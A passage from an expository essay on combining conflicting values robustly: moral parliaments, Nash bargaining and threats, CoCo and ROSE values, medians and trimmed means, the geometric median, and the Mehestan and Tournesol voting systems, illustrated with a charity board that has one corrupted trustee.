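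Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament that makes decisions one at a time may choose a series of acts that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. Settling a whole lifetime of decisions in one session avoids this problem, but no one could work out what the parliament would decide. They recommend relying on common sense and convening the parliament for well-defined decisions with real moral stakes.

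### Parliaments in software

Some writers want such a parliament to guide AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated version in which an AI simulates stakeholders with different values, has them deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follows the outcome. The paper warns that this would not guarantee that AIs benefit us.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a tool in 2024 that helps donors divide money among charities. Users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, which include moral values and attitudes to risk, and choose a decision rule. As a test, the organisation built a parliament to represent the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, based on a 2019 survey of its members. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates chose among nine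 hypothetical projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | What it funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Prevention of global catastrophes |
| Highest weighted total utility | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture from several areas |
| Each worldview spends its own share | The widest mixture |

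The delegates were the same throughout, so someone who can choose the rule has considerable power over the result.

The organisation ran another experiment that comes close to testing exaggeration. It multiplied by ten the assumed scale of the Cassandra Fund, an invented project that campaigns for laws against existential threats. The fund had done poorly under every rule compared. After the change, adding up weighted utilities and a bargaining rule both favoured the fund, but approval voting still did not.

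Approval voting's resistance has limits, because all the worldviews share the same assumption about a project's scale. Rethink Priorities found that a user who raised the assumed scale far enough could make even Artists without Borders, an invented arts project, the top choice of almost every worldview. Q could therefore corrupt the facts that the honest delegates rely on instead of tampering with the ballots.

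## Bargaining between components, and threats

The delegates in a moral parliament are supposed to strike deals, but the proposal doesn't specify which ones. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, deals with parties who could all gain by agreeing but want different agreements. It measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the standard formula for choosing an agreement, which John Nash published in 1950, to moral theories.

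### The weighted Nash formula

Let $u_i(a)$ be component $i$'s utility for option $a$, $d_i$ its utility at the disagreement point, and $p_i$ its weight. Among the options that leave no component below its disagreement level, the rule picks the one that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

The options include lotteries, which count at their expected utility.

A component cannot increase its influence by inflating its utilities. If it multiplies them all by a thousand, its gain from every option grows a thousandfold, so every option's product grows by the same factor, $1000^{p_i}$, and the ranking doesn't change. If it adds a constant to them all, the constant cancels when its gains are calculated.

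Copying a theory doesn't help either, because $x^{\alpha}x^{\beta}=x^{\alpha+\beta}$. Two identical theories with credences of 10% and 20% have the same effect as one with 30%. (As before, this assumes that the copies share the original's weight.)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which option comes first:

$$\sum_i p_i \log\big(u_i(a)-d_i\big).$$

If we read the credences as probabilities, this is the expected logarithm of the gain. Raising a component's gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 100 to 200, so the rule tends to give every component a reasonable share. Suppose two theories value three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and both get 0 if they disagree. If we have 80% credence in the first theory, maximizing the credence-weighted sum of utilities selects that theory's favourite outright. The Nash formula gives the compromise (0.7,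 0.7) a two-thirds chance and the favourite one third.

### A proportional chance of disaster

In the charity example, suppose each trustee's disagreement level is the value of their worst option. If only the four honest trustees took part, they would choose B, because its gains multiply to 8² × 10² = 6,400, compared with 10² × 6² = 3,600 for A. If P1 and P2 tripled their numbers, both products would grow ninefold and B would still win, so this rule, like normalisation, ignores real differences in stakes.

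Now suppose Q reports 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for X. Choosing A or B for certain gives Q no gain, and choosing X for certain gives the honest trustees none, so all three products are zero. Only a lottery can do better. If X has probability $x$ and B has the rest, the product is

$$[8(1-x)]^2\,[10(1-x)]^2\,x = 6400\,(1-x)^4x,$$

which is largest at $x = 1/5$. Moving some of B's probability to A would lower it. The charity therefore gets an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of ruin, which is worth 28.8 points to the honest trustees instead of 36.

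X's probability equals Q's weight, whatever that weight is. As long as X leaves the honest trustees exactly at their disagreement level, Q cannot get more than his share by changing his report. Such proportional influence seems fair for a sincere minority, but it gives a hostile component with a weight of 1% a 1% chance of the disaster it wants.

The breakdown point doesn't capture this, because it concerns outcomes that corrupted components can force for certain. Even four corrupted trustees couldn't make X certain, because the one honest trustee would then gain nothing, which would make the product zero. But one corrupted trustee can give X a 20% chance, and two can give it 40%.

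Q can also determine the outcome of the close decision. If he reports 1 for A and 0 for the rest, A's product is 3,600 and B's is zero. Every lottery scores lower than A alone. For example, a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B scores about 3,540. A therefore wins outright. Q's sincere values of 10 for X, 5 for A and 0 for B give the same result.

Banning lotteries would make things worse, because any trustee could then block an option by ranking it last. If Q reported valuing only X, all three options would tie at zero, and the formula could not choose between them.

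Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticise how the rule treats gambles, using the example of James, who is unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it receives, the Nash formula can justify splitting, but a suitably weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one cause scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy with the coin. In the charity's case there is no harmless way to split, so Q's share is a chance of ruin.

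### Choosing the disagreement point

When people bargain, their circumstances usually determine what will happen if talks fail. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so the decision-maker has to choose this outcome, called the disagreement point, for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result for each theory, the random-dictatorship lottery, and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing. They find none of these uniquely compelling.

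The choice determines whether a theory with low credence can control the decision. Suppose theory 1 has high credence and favours $a_1$, while theory 2 has low credence and favours $a_2$. If these are the only two options, apart from lotteries between them, the formula selects $a_2$ outright when

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-u_1(d)} \times \frac{u_2(a_2)-u_2(d)}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}.$$

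The first fraction is what theory 1 loses by accepting $a_2$ instead of $a_1$, divided by what it would further lose if there were no agreement. Suppose theory 1 loses 1 point by accepting $a_2$ and would lose another 1,000 from disagreement. For theory 2, let $a_2$ be 1 point better than $a_1$ and 2 points better than disagreement. The right-hand side is then 1/1,000 × 2 = 0.002. With 1% credence in theory 2, the left-hand side is about 0.01, so the bargain selects $a_2$. Theory 1 has nearly all the credence, but its bargaining position is very weak because it would lose so much from disagreement.

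This can't happen in a two-option choice if the disagreement point gives each theory the utility of its worst option. Theory 2's preferred option is then chosen with probability equal to the credence in Theory 2, so someone with a one-in-a-million credence that insects suffer would choose the option that favors insects with a one-in-a-million probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash approach is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than adding up utilities, though not immune.

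Using the worst option as the disagreement point is dangerous when there are more options. Suppose Q again adds D, the disastrous fourth option that each honest trustee scores at −30. Their disagreement level falls from 0 to −30, so X now gives each of them a gain of 30. If Q reports 1 for X and 0 for everything else, the best lottery gives X about an 87% chance and B about 13%. If the honest trustees scored D below −36, X would have a 100% chance.

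Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest keeping bad options from shifting the disagreement point by excluding any option that is worse than an alternative for some theory and better for none. This excludes D as long as Q prefers X to D. But Q can prevent D's exclusion with the same report as under range scaling, 1 for D and 0.99 for X. The lottery is the same as before, because Q's numbers for A, B and X have only changed scale.

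A fixed disagreement point avoids the problem with D. Suppose that if talks fail the charity runs no new programme, which each honest trustee values at 5. If Q reports 0 for this outcome, 0 for A and B, and 1 for X, then X's chance falls to about 8.5%. But if Q claims to be fairly content with no programme and reports 0.4 for it, any agreement must give X a chance of at least 40%. Such agreements exist, since a lottery with 17% for A, 42% for B and 41% for X is worth slightly more than 5 to every honest trustee. The fixed point guarantees each honest trustee 5 points but lets Q take nearly everything above that.

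The random-dictatorship lottery does no better when Q reports that he wants only X. It already gives X a 20% chance, and no other lottery is at least as good for all five trustees.

The result also depends on how decisions are grouped. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is split evenly between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people. If Jenny applies the formula to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which satisfies each theory's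 stronger preference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence as a serious defect, because any grouping that leaves out some of one's decisions seems arbitrary. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer a version of adding up utilities. Bundling decisions would help the charity if Q also wanted something harmless, because the other components could grant that in return for a lower chance of X, but it would not help against a component that wants only ruin.

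### The case for geometric averaging

When the weights sum to one, the Nash product is a geometric mean of the components' gains, whereas a weighted sum of utilities is an arithmetic mean. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) argues for the geometric mean by imagining someone who has forgotten who she is. As a utilitarian, she would maximise her average expected utility across all the people she might be, but as an egalitarian she would maximise the expected utility of whoever is worst off.

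Maximizing average utility and maximizing the minimum both need a common scale, and each is vulnerable to a different extreme. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so he dominates the average. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can gain very little utility, so everyone else must make sacrifices to raise the minimum.

Garrabrant shows that the Nash solution reconciles the two approaches. Given everyone's weights and zero points, their utilities can be rescaled so that both approaches recommend the same choice. The rescaling gives everyone a utility of exactly 1 at the option that maximises the expected logarithm of utility. Near 1, a small change in utility changes its logarithm by almost the same amount, so moving slightly towards an option with a higher average would raise the average logarithm. The average logarithm is already at its maximum, so no option has a higher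 average. If nobody can rise above 1 without someone else falling below it, the chosen option also maximises the minimum.

In the charity example, this rescaling gives Q's points more weight. The lottery of 80% B and 20% X gives P1 and P2 6.4 points each, P3 and P4 8 each, and Q 0.2. Dividing each trustee's numbers by these amounts gives totals of 4.625 for A, 5 for B and 5 for X. The lottery now gives each trustee 1 point, for a total of 5, and no option or lottery has a higher total. The rescaling turns Q's single point for X into 5 points and P1's 8 points for B into 1.25. The formula treats Q like Oscar, as someone who gets little from any agreement and so deserves extra help.

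Garrabrant recommends the Nash solution as the default when there is no principled way to compare people's utilities. But the argument takes the zero points as given, and Q can gain by shifting them.

Another objection is that the rule breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. A mixture of two equally good options therefore can't be better than either. But the Nash formula scores B and X at zero and a lottery between them above zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note the violation but don't think it counts against the approach by itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness has to break some axiom of expected utility theory.

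The violation causes trouble after the draw. If the lottery picks B and the trustees apply the formula again, B still scores zero, so they should hold another draw. They will never act unless they commit to the first result. When the minority is sincere, a defender can reasonably justify this commitment by saying that Q has already had his fair chance. But if the lottery picks X, the same commitment requires the honest trustees to ruin their own charity.

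### How threats pay

So far the disagreement point has been fixed before bargaining begins. In a 1953 paper, Nash let the parties choose it. Each party picks a threat, meaning what it will do if talks fail, and the result of the two threats becomes the disagreement point in the bargaining formula. A party may choose a threat that it would never want to carry out, because the threat improves its share of the agreement.

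*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors. Each can work at an airport with 80 customers or at a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and Vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The table gives their daily profits in dollars, with Vendor 1's first.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
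|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $400 in total. If Vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 together, so Vendor 1 could pay him to move.

To find the payment, Kalai and Kalai divide the game into a competitive part and a cooperative part, and call the result the CoCo value. For profits $u_1$ and $u_2$,

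$$(u_1,u_2)=\left(\tfrac{u_1-u_2}{2},\tfrac{u_2-u_1}{2}\right)+\left(\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{2},\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{2}\right).$$

In the competitive part, each vendor tries to earn more than the other. Both choose the beach, where Vendor 1 earns $200 more than Vendor 2, so this part gives her $100 and him −$100. In the cooperative part, they maximise the total and share it equally, getting $340 each. The CoCo value is therefore $440 for Vendor 1 and $240 for Vendor 2. She works at the beach, earns $600 and pays him $160 to work at the airport.

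The method requires binding agreements and side payments, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to both parties. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) reports that, under those conditions, the major theories that let parties choose their threats all give the same answer. For more than two players, *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) defines a similar value that gives each player an average of the threat powers of all the coalitions that include that player.

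Suppose Vendor 2 acquires a smoke machine that costs Vendor 1 $200 a day wherever she works and costs him nothing to run. In the competitive part, he turns it on and her lead disappears. The CoCo value becomes $340 each, so he gains $100 from a machine he never uses. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor gives the general rate. An option that its owner doesn't care about, and that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, earns its owner $500. Parties who expect to divide their gains this way have a reason to invent worse and worse threats.

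One axiom behind the CoCo value is that gaining an option never lowers a player's value. Kalai and Kalai think it natural for an arbiter to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them for it. Diffractor would drop this axiom, citing the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent swerves. If that driver then gets a wheel, the opponent can demand that he swerve.

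Diffractor's first remedy is to let the parties fall back on an equilibrium, in which each does what is best for itself given what the other does, and then share the remaining gains equally. This rules out threats that a party would regret carrying out. But the smoke machine costs nothing to run, so Vendor 2 is equally well off with it on or off. Both are equilibria, and the remedy doesn't settle the case. Diffractor admits that the method often leaves many possible fallback points and no principled way to choose among them.

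### The ROSE value

The same author later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. A hypothetical coin toss decides which party commits first. That party assumes the other will respond in its own interest, and gives it just enough to make it choose an action that is better for both.

If Vendor 1 goes first, she commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 by joining her there, so she makes sure he gets $100 for going to the airport instead and keeps $580 of their combined $680. If Vendor 2 goes first, his best move is to commit to the beach. Vendor 1 could then earn $300 by joining him. If she went to the airport instead, they would earn $440 together, so he could bring her up to $300 and keep $140. She proposes that he take the airport while she earns $600 at the beach, which raises their total to $680. He still gets $140, and she keeps $540. Averaging the two cases gives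 $560 for Vendor 1 and $120 for Vendor 2.

The smoke machine doesn't change these figures. If Vendor 2 commits to running it, he lowers both what Vendor 1 would earn alone and what they could earn together by $200 each, so he can't extract any more.

A conditional threat still works. Suppose the machine affects Vendor 1 only when she is at the beach. If Vendor 2 goes first, he commits to the beach with the machine on. She would then earn only $100 by joining him, so she would choose the airport without being paid, and he would earn $200 instead of $140.

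| Smoke machine | CoCo value (Vendor 1, Vendor 2) | ROSE value (Vendor 1, Vendor 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Costs Vendor 1 $200 anywhere | $340, $340 | $560, $120 |
| Costs Vendor 1 $200 at the beach | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |

The conditional threat earns Vendor 2 $30 under ROSE, compared with $80 under CoCo. But ROSE's resistance to threats leaves the weaker party worse off even when he makes none. If Vendor 2 has no smoke machine and just sells at the beach, he gets half as much under ROSE as under CoCo.

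The ROSE value's creator doubts that it is the final answer. Open problems include conditional threats and deriving the value from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. The first extension to more than two parties could leave a party with less than it could secure alone, which a second version fixed. Side payments aren't possible between moral theories, and without them there can be several ROSE solutions, and the creator has not proved that one always exists.

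Calculating either value also requires knowing the parties' payoffs. Suppose Q can bring about X on his own by leaking documents, while the honest trustees act as one party and can transfer points to him. If the leak is worth nothing to Q, the CoCo value gives each side 18 of the 36 points that B is worth, while the ROSE value gives the honest trustees all 36.

Q can do better by claiming he would enjoy the leak. If he says it would be worth 30 points to him, the CoCo value gives him 33 and leaves the others with 3. The ROSE value gives him 30 and leaves them with 6, because it now treats the leak as something he would do for its own sake. Q only has to lie about his preferences, but a reader commenting on Diffractor's post raised a similar worry about equilibrium fallback points, which give parties a reason to change theirs before bargaining begins.

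## Medians and trimmed averages of scores

Giving each option the median of its scores, or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest, limits the influence of extreme scores. Statisticians use this approach when they suspect that some of their data are bad, and it doesn't require them to know where the extreme values came from. Bargaining, by contrast, gives a participant a share of the result even if he wants only ruin, and he can get more by lying about his preferences.

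### Why a minority cannot move a median far

Suppose the five trustees have to agree on how much to spend on programme A, and their ideal amounts are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 thousand dollars. The average and the median are both 50. If the trustee who wants 90 reports 290, the average rises to 90, the amount he wants. The median stays at 50 if he reports any amount above 50, and falls if he reports less than 50.

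A corrupted minority of any size cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports, because that would require corrupting at least half of all reports.

The median also gives the trustees no reason to lie if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each trustee has an ideal amount and likes the result less the further it moves from that amount in either direction. Hervé Moulin published this result in 1980, and it holds for coalitions as well as individuals, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. With an even number of voters, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can reward lying. If two voters want 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin's remedy amounts to adding an odd number of fictitious voters.

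### From one number to a choice among options

One way to choose among several options is to pick the one with the highest median score. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) suggests a rule of this kind, majority judgment, for combining people's views of what an AI system should bring about.

The table applies it to the charity, with every trustee's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Q reports 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for X. The last column drops the highest and lowest score for each option and averages the other three.

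| Option | P1 and P2 | P3 and P4 | Q | Median | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the median rule, A wins and X cannot win. Trimming produces a tie, because the remaining scores for A and B each add up to 2.6. If the trustees toss a coin, the honest four lose 2 points on average on their original scale, compared with 4 under the median. Q cannot do better than a tie, since trimming would drop any more extreme report too.

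Q had to lie to make A win under the median rule. With his sincere scores of 1 for X, 0.5 for A and 0 for B, A's median would be 0.6 and B's would be 0.8. Q wants A to beat B, so he gains from any exaggeration that achieves it. Moulin's result doesn't rule out this lie because Q doesn't care whether A's score ends up near 0.5.

Two corrupted trustees cannot force X under the median rule, even without a cap on scores, but three can, so the breakdown point is 3/5. If the rule instead drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, with no cap, two corrupted trustees are enough, because they can both give X an enormous score and only one of those scores is dropped.

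This protection depends on the honest trustees giving X similar scores. Suppose four honest trustees score a good plan at 10, 7, 4 and 1, and a bad plan at 9, 6, 3 and 0, so all four prefer the good plan. If a fifth, corrupted trustee gives the good plan 0 and the bad plan 10, the good plan's median is 4 and the bad plan's is 6, so the bad plan wins. The breakdown point is then only 1/5.

Taking a median requires comparing different trustees' scores, so the scores need a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding a constant to all of one trustee's scores never changes which option has the highest total, but it can change which has the highest median. Rescaling each trustee's scores to run from 0 to 1 solves this problem in this case, because every honest trustee then gives the good plan 1 and the bad plan 0.

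Earlier, rescaling allowed Q to win by adding D, the option that would leave the trustees liable for the charity's debts. This doesn't work when scores are combined by taking medians. Adding D raises every honest trustee's score for X to 0.75. If Q gives X a score of 1 and everything else 0, the medians are 0.9 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.75 for X.

### A formal definition of fanaticism

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define fanaticism mathematically and compare how well several rules avoid it. Let $f(T)$ be the ranking of actions that a rule produces from a set of theories $T$ and their credences. Add some new theories $T_{\text{new}}$ to an existing set $T_{\text{old}}$. The new ones are dominant if

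$$f(T_{\text{old}} \cup T_{\text{new}}) = f(T_{\text{new}}) \neq f(T_{\text{old}}).$$

In other words, the combined ranking is the one the new theories would produce alone, even though the old theories rank the actions differently. A rule is $k$-fanatical if, for every set of old theories and every set of actions, someone could add dominant theories with a total credence of at most $k$. It is Pascalian if this holds for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5.

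Adding up credence-weighted scores is provably Pascalian. For example, suppose a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left room contains four people. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores left at −1 and right at −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of absolute duties that scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The weighted totals are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so the robot enters the right room, which scores higher only under the theory with 1% credence.

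Their first alternative is a weighted trimmed mean. For each action, it removes the lowest-scoring theories, up to a combined credence of $k$, and the highest-scoring theories up to the same limit. With $k = 0.1$, the theory of duties is removed and the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not fanatical for theories with a combined credence of up to $k$, but is fanatical above that. In the charity example, each trustee has a weight of 20%, so trimming 10% removes no scores, and Q can still force X by giving it 37 points on the original scale. Trimming 20% removes one score at each end.

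Their second alternative is the highest weighted median, which is not $k$-fanatical for any $k$ below 0.5. This result is weaker than it may sound, because they call a rule fanatical only if a small group of theories can control it whatever the other theories are. If even one set of other theories can prevent this, the rule is not fanatical. In the example of the good and bad plans, one trustee out of five dominates the median. Szabo and colleagues chose their definition because they don't regard a low-credence theory that breaks a tie as fanatical. Someone facing Q, however, needs to know whether Q can win against the particular trustees on the board.

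### When trimming is the best possible rule

Guo and Kong (2024) show in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that trimming is sometimes the best possible rule. Suppose $n$ experts each say whether it will rain tomorrow. The honest ones are equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in ways the rule's designer doesn't know. The other $k$ experts know the true answer, see everyone's reports and work together to mislead.

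The rule turns the number of "yes" reports into a probability of rain. Its loss is the distance between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Its regret is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster, who sees only the honest reports and knows how their mistakes are correlated. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. When the adversaries' share $\gamma = k/n$ is below a certain bound, that rule is the truncated mean, which drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and averages the rest.

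Its regret is

$$e\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-2\gamma},$$

where $e$ is the probability that an honest expert is wrong. To see where this comes from, consider a dry day. The $n-k$ honest experts give $(n-k)e$ false alarms on average, if they are equally likely to err on dry and wet days. The adversaries add $k$ more. Dropping $k$ reports at each end leaves $n-2k$ reports, which in the worst case still include all the honest false alarms. The average forecast is therefore $(n-k)e/(n-2k)$. If the numbers of experts and adversaries both double, this fraction stays the same, so the regret depends on the adversaries' share and not on their number.

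Adding experts would help if the honest experts' mistakes were independent, because the majority would then almost always be right. But the rule also has to work when the added experts repeat the same mistakes.

For example, suppose the honest experts are right 80% of the time and the chance of rain is 50%. With one adversary among ten experts, or a hundred among a thousand, the truncated mean has a regret of 0.225, compared with 0.28 for a plain average. The regret reaches 0.5 when the adversaries' share is at its bound of 37.5%. A forecaster could do equally well by ignoring the experts, and above the bound that is the best rule.

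This rule requires knowing $k$, and regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in guessing it. Under squared loss, the best rule also depends on the experts' accuracy and the prior probability of rain. If those are all unknown, no rule does better than always forecasting 1/2.

Guo and Kong tested their rule for squared loss on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures to predict whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats. They added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The rule beat plain averaging, which got much worse as the number of adversaries grew, but a majority vote did nearly as well as the rule because the classifiers were accurate. When a few adversaries answered at random instead, plain averaging did better.

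The proof doesn't show that trimming is best for the trustees, because it covers equally accurate experts who are estimating the same fact. The trustees disagree about A and B because they want different things, and an extreme score may come from someone with an unusually large stake in the outcome. Guo and Kong also found that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage in a more general version of the forecasting problem.

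### Scores with many dimensions

Sometimes the components have to agree on a whole list of numbers, such as a budget for several programmes or the parameters of a machine-learning model. Each report is then a point in space. The geometric median is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the reported points $\theta_i$:

$$z = \arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z - \theta_i \rVert.$$

If every component pulls $z$ towards its own report with equal force, regardless of distance, the geometric median is the point where the forces balance. If $z$ were very far from the honest reports, they would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, so no minority could hold it there.

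The charity's scores for A, B and X can serve as coordinates. With Q's report of (1, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1, 0.8, 0), which is what P1 and P2 reported, and A wins again. If Q instead gives X an arbitrarily large score, the median moves to about (0.8, 0.9, 0.06), so B wins and X stays far behind.

A minority has limited influence but may still gain by lying. A rule is α-strategyproof if a voter's honest vote never leads to an outcome more than 1 + α times as far from his ideal as the outcome of his best lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a three-voter case that requires an α of about 0.15, and prove that no α is large enough for every case.

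The worst cases arise when the other voters' reports lie almost along a line, as they might if people disagreed sharply about taxes but hardly at all about parks. The geometric median moves easily along that line, where opposing camps pull against each other, and with difficulty away from it. Let Λ be the ratio of the greatest resistance to the least. With very many voters, whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, the gain from lying does have a limit. The value of α that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove is at least

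$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} - 1.$$

This is zero when the resistance is equal in all directions, 0.25 when Λ is 4 and about 4 when Λ is 100. Polarisation therefore weakens the guarantee. It could also reinforce itself, because a strategic voter does best by reporting a point closer to the line. If everyone is strategic, the reports become more polarised and the incentive to lie grows. The paper notes, though, that a voter needs a very particular ideal point to gain much.

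Taking the median of each coordinate separately is strategyproof for individuals, though not for coalitions. But the result can make no sense. If three trustees each want to give the whole budget to a different programme, each programme's median is zero and none of them gets any money. The geometric median gives each programme a third.

### Items that only an attacker has rated

All these methods assume that honest reports outnumber corrupted ones. On a website with millions of videos, most people rate only a few, and an attacker may be the only person to have rated a particular video. The video's median score is then whatever score the attacker gave it. The trimmed mean has the same weakness.

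Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore set a different goal: removing any one voter should change each item's score by at most a chosen amount $L$. They achieve this for a single item with the quadratically regularised median,

$$\arg\min_z \left( \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - \theta_i| \right).$$

The sum by itself would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score back to zero with a force of $z/L$, while each rater pulls with a force of at most 1. A single attacker can therefore move the score by at most $L$, however large a score he reports, and a group of $F$ attackers can move it by at most $F \times L$.

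A few honest raters face the same limit. With $L = 0.1$, three people who all give a video 1 can raise its score only to 0.3. In the charity, the four honest trustees would raise both A and B to 0.4, and Q could then break the tie by moving A to 0.5 and B to 0.3. The method works better when each item has many raters or $L$ is larger.

### Mehestan's common scale

The regularised median still needs scores on a common scale. Rescaling each person's scores from 0 to 1 won't provide one when people have rated different items. Suppose four videos have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters see only the first three and score them −3, −2 and 0. The other half see only the last three and score them 0, 4 and 6. The two groups agree completely about the videos but use different zeros and units. After rescaling, the first group's scores are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's are 0, 2/3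 and 1. The third video now gets the top score from the first group, because they never saw the fourth, but only 2/3 from the second.

Mehestan, the voting algorithm that Allouah and colleagues propose, puts everyone's scores on a common scale before combining them. It finds the scale by comparing raters' scores on the items they have in common. Both groups score the second and third videos 2/3 apart, so neither scale needs stretching. But the first group scores those two videos 1/3 higher than the second group does, so Mehestan moves the first group's scores down by 1/6 and the second group's up by 1/6. The four videos then have scores of −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6 on the common scale, with gaps in the same proportions as the true gaps.

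The second step takes the regularised median of each item's scores. A malicious voter could also try to distort the common scale, so Mehestan limits each voter's influence on the stretching and shifting. It uses an average that pulls outlying values into a window, and the window widens as more voters take part. Each operation has a limit of $L/7$, and together they keep a voter's total effect on any score below $L$.

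Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers preferences on which all voters agree, as long as every two raters share some items that they score differently and each item has at least

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest gap}}\right)^2$$

raters. For the four videos, this is 128/$L$, or 1,280 raters per video when $L$ is 0.1. A smaller $L$ gives more protection but requires more participation.

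In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, far fewer people were enough for good results. Each honest voter had a random scale, and the measure of success was the correlation between the output and the true scores. Without attackers, Mehestan recovered the true scores once people rated enough items, whereas rescaling each voter separately and taking medians did not. But when ratings were very scarce, separate rescaling did better, because too few voters had rated the same items.

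They then added malicious voters who rated every item, while honest voters rated only about 8% of them, so malicious voters could cast as many votes on a typical item as honest ones while making up only about 7% of all voters. Mehestan with $L = 0.1$ withstood them better than a version with no limit, which did poorly. But the experiment didn't test the worst case, because the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores and didn't try to exploit the rule.

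### How Tournesol uses these rules

Tournesol is a platform on which volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Since September 2023, it has used a system described in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised September 2024) to combine their judgements. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos.

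The system adapts Mehestan and adds a defence against fake accounts, which a limit on each voter's influence cannot provide. Users with an email address from a trusted organisation start with full trust, and users can vouch for one another. A user can add at most four times his own trust to the total, however many accounts he vouches for. People without trust can still vote, but on each video they share an extra allowance of voting weight equal to 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight.

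Tournesol sets $L$ at 0.1. If no trusted user has rated a video, fake accounts have a combined weight of at most 2, however many there are, so they can move its score by at most 0.2 when Tournesol combines the scores. That is about 20 points on the displayed scale, which runs from −100 to 100.

The system finds a common scale using the 100 most active users with enough trust. Many of the resulting scores are still more than 30 standard deviations from the average, so a few users could greatly shift a plain average.

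The final score is a regularised 20% quantile instead of a median. Roughly, a video gets a given score only if about 80% of the voting weight supports at least that score. Hoang and colleagues chose this to favour videos that almost everyone finds good over videos that half the users love and the other half hate. It also makes it harder to promote a bad video but easier to bury a good one, since little more than a fifth of the weight can pull a score down.

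The evidence that this works against attackers comes from simulations in which untrustworthy users had preferences opposite to those of the average honest user. A smaller $L$ made the scores more resilient, but a larger one made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy. The simulations assumed that everyone who started with full trust deserved it. The paper reports no measured attack on the live platform.

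### What honest minorities lose

A rule that ignores unusual scores also ignores the scores of honest people with unusual needs. Suppose a fifth honest trustee, who agrees with P3 and P4, replaces Q on the board. P1 and P2 then learn that B would harm the people they represent, so they lower their scores for B from 0.8 to 0.

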